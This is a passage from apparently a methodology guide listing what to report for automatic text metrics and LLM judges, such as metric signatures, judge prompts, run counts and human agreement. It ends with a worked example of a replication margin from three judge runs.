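- the exact variant, such as "ROUGE-2 F1", with the package and its version, or the full sacreBLEU signature
- the settings for capital letters, tokenization, stemming, smoothing and sentence breaks, and the way the software combined several references or texts
- the name, release and size of the test set, and who or what wrote the references
- a confidence interval from resampling the texts
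- the outputs and references themselves, or the reason for withholding them
- evidence that the score follows human ratings on this kind of text, or a statement that it serves only to detect change

For a judge, it should include:

- the model name that the provider returned, the company hosting it and the dates of the first and last calls
- for a judge on the team's own machines, the exact copy of the model, the number format, the serving software and its version, and the type and number of GPUs
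- the full prompt, with the order of the answers and any reference
- the temperature, or a statement that the model doesn't accept one, along with the reasoning effort and any seed
- the number of runs, their timing, the rule for combining them and the number of unreadable answers
- the spread between runs, separately from the uncertainty due to the choice of texts
- the number of human-labelled texts, the agreement between the people, and the judge's pass rate on good texts and catch rate on bad ones, for each system
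- results from a second judge and from swapping the order of answers
- the scored texts, every raw response and the script that turns the responses into the published numbers

The last item to publish is the margin within which a rerun would count as a successful replication. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* suggests two standard deviations around the reported average as one option, and recommends basing the number of runs on how uncertain the results turn out to be. The publisher's three leads of 5.5, 6.25 and 6.0 points average 5.9, with a standard deviation of 0.38, so a single rerun on the same saved summaries should give a lead between about 5.2 and 6.7. Three runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, so the publisher would do better to run the judge ten times before printing that range.
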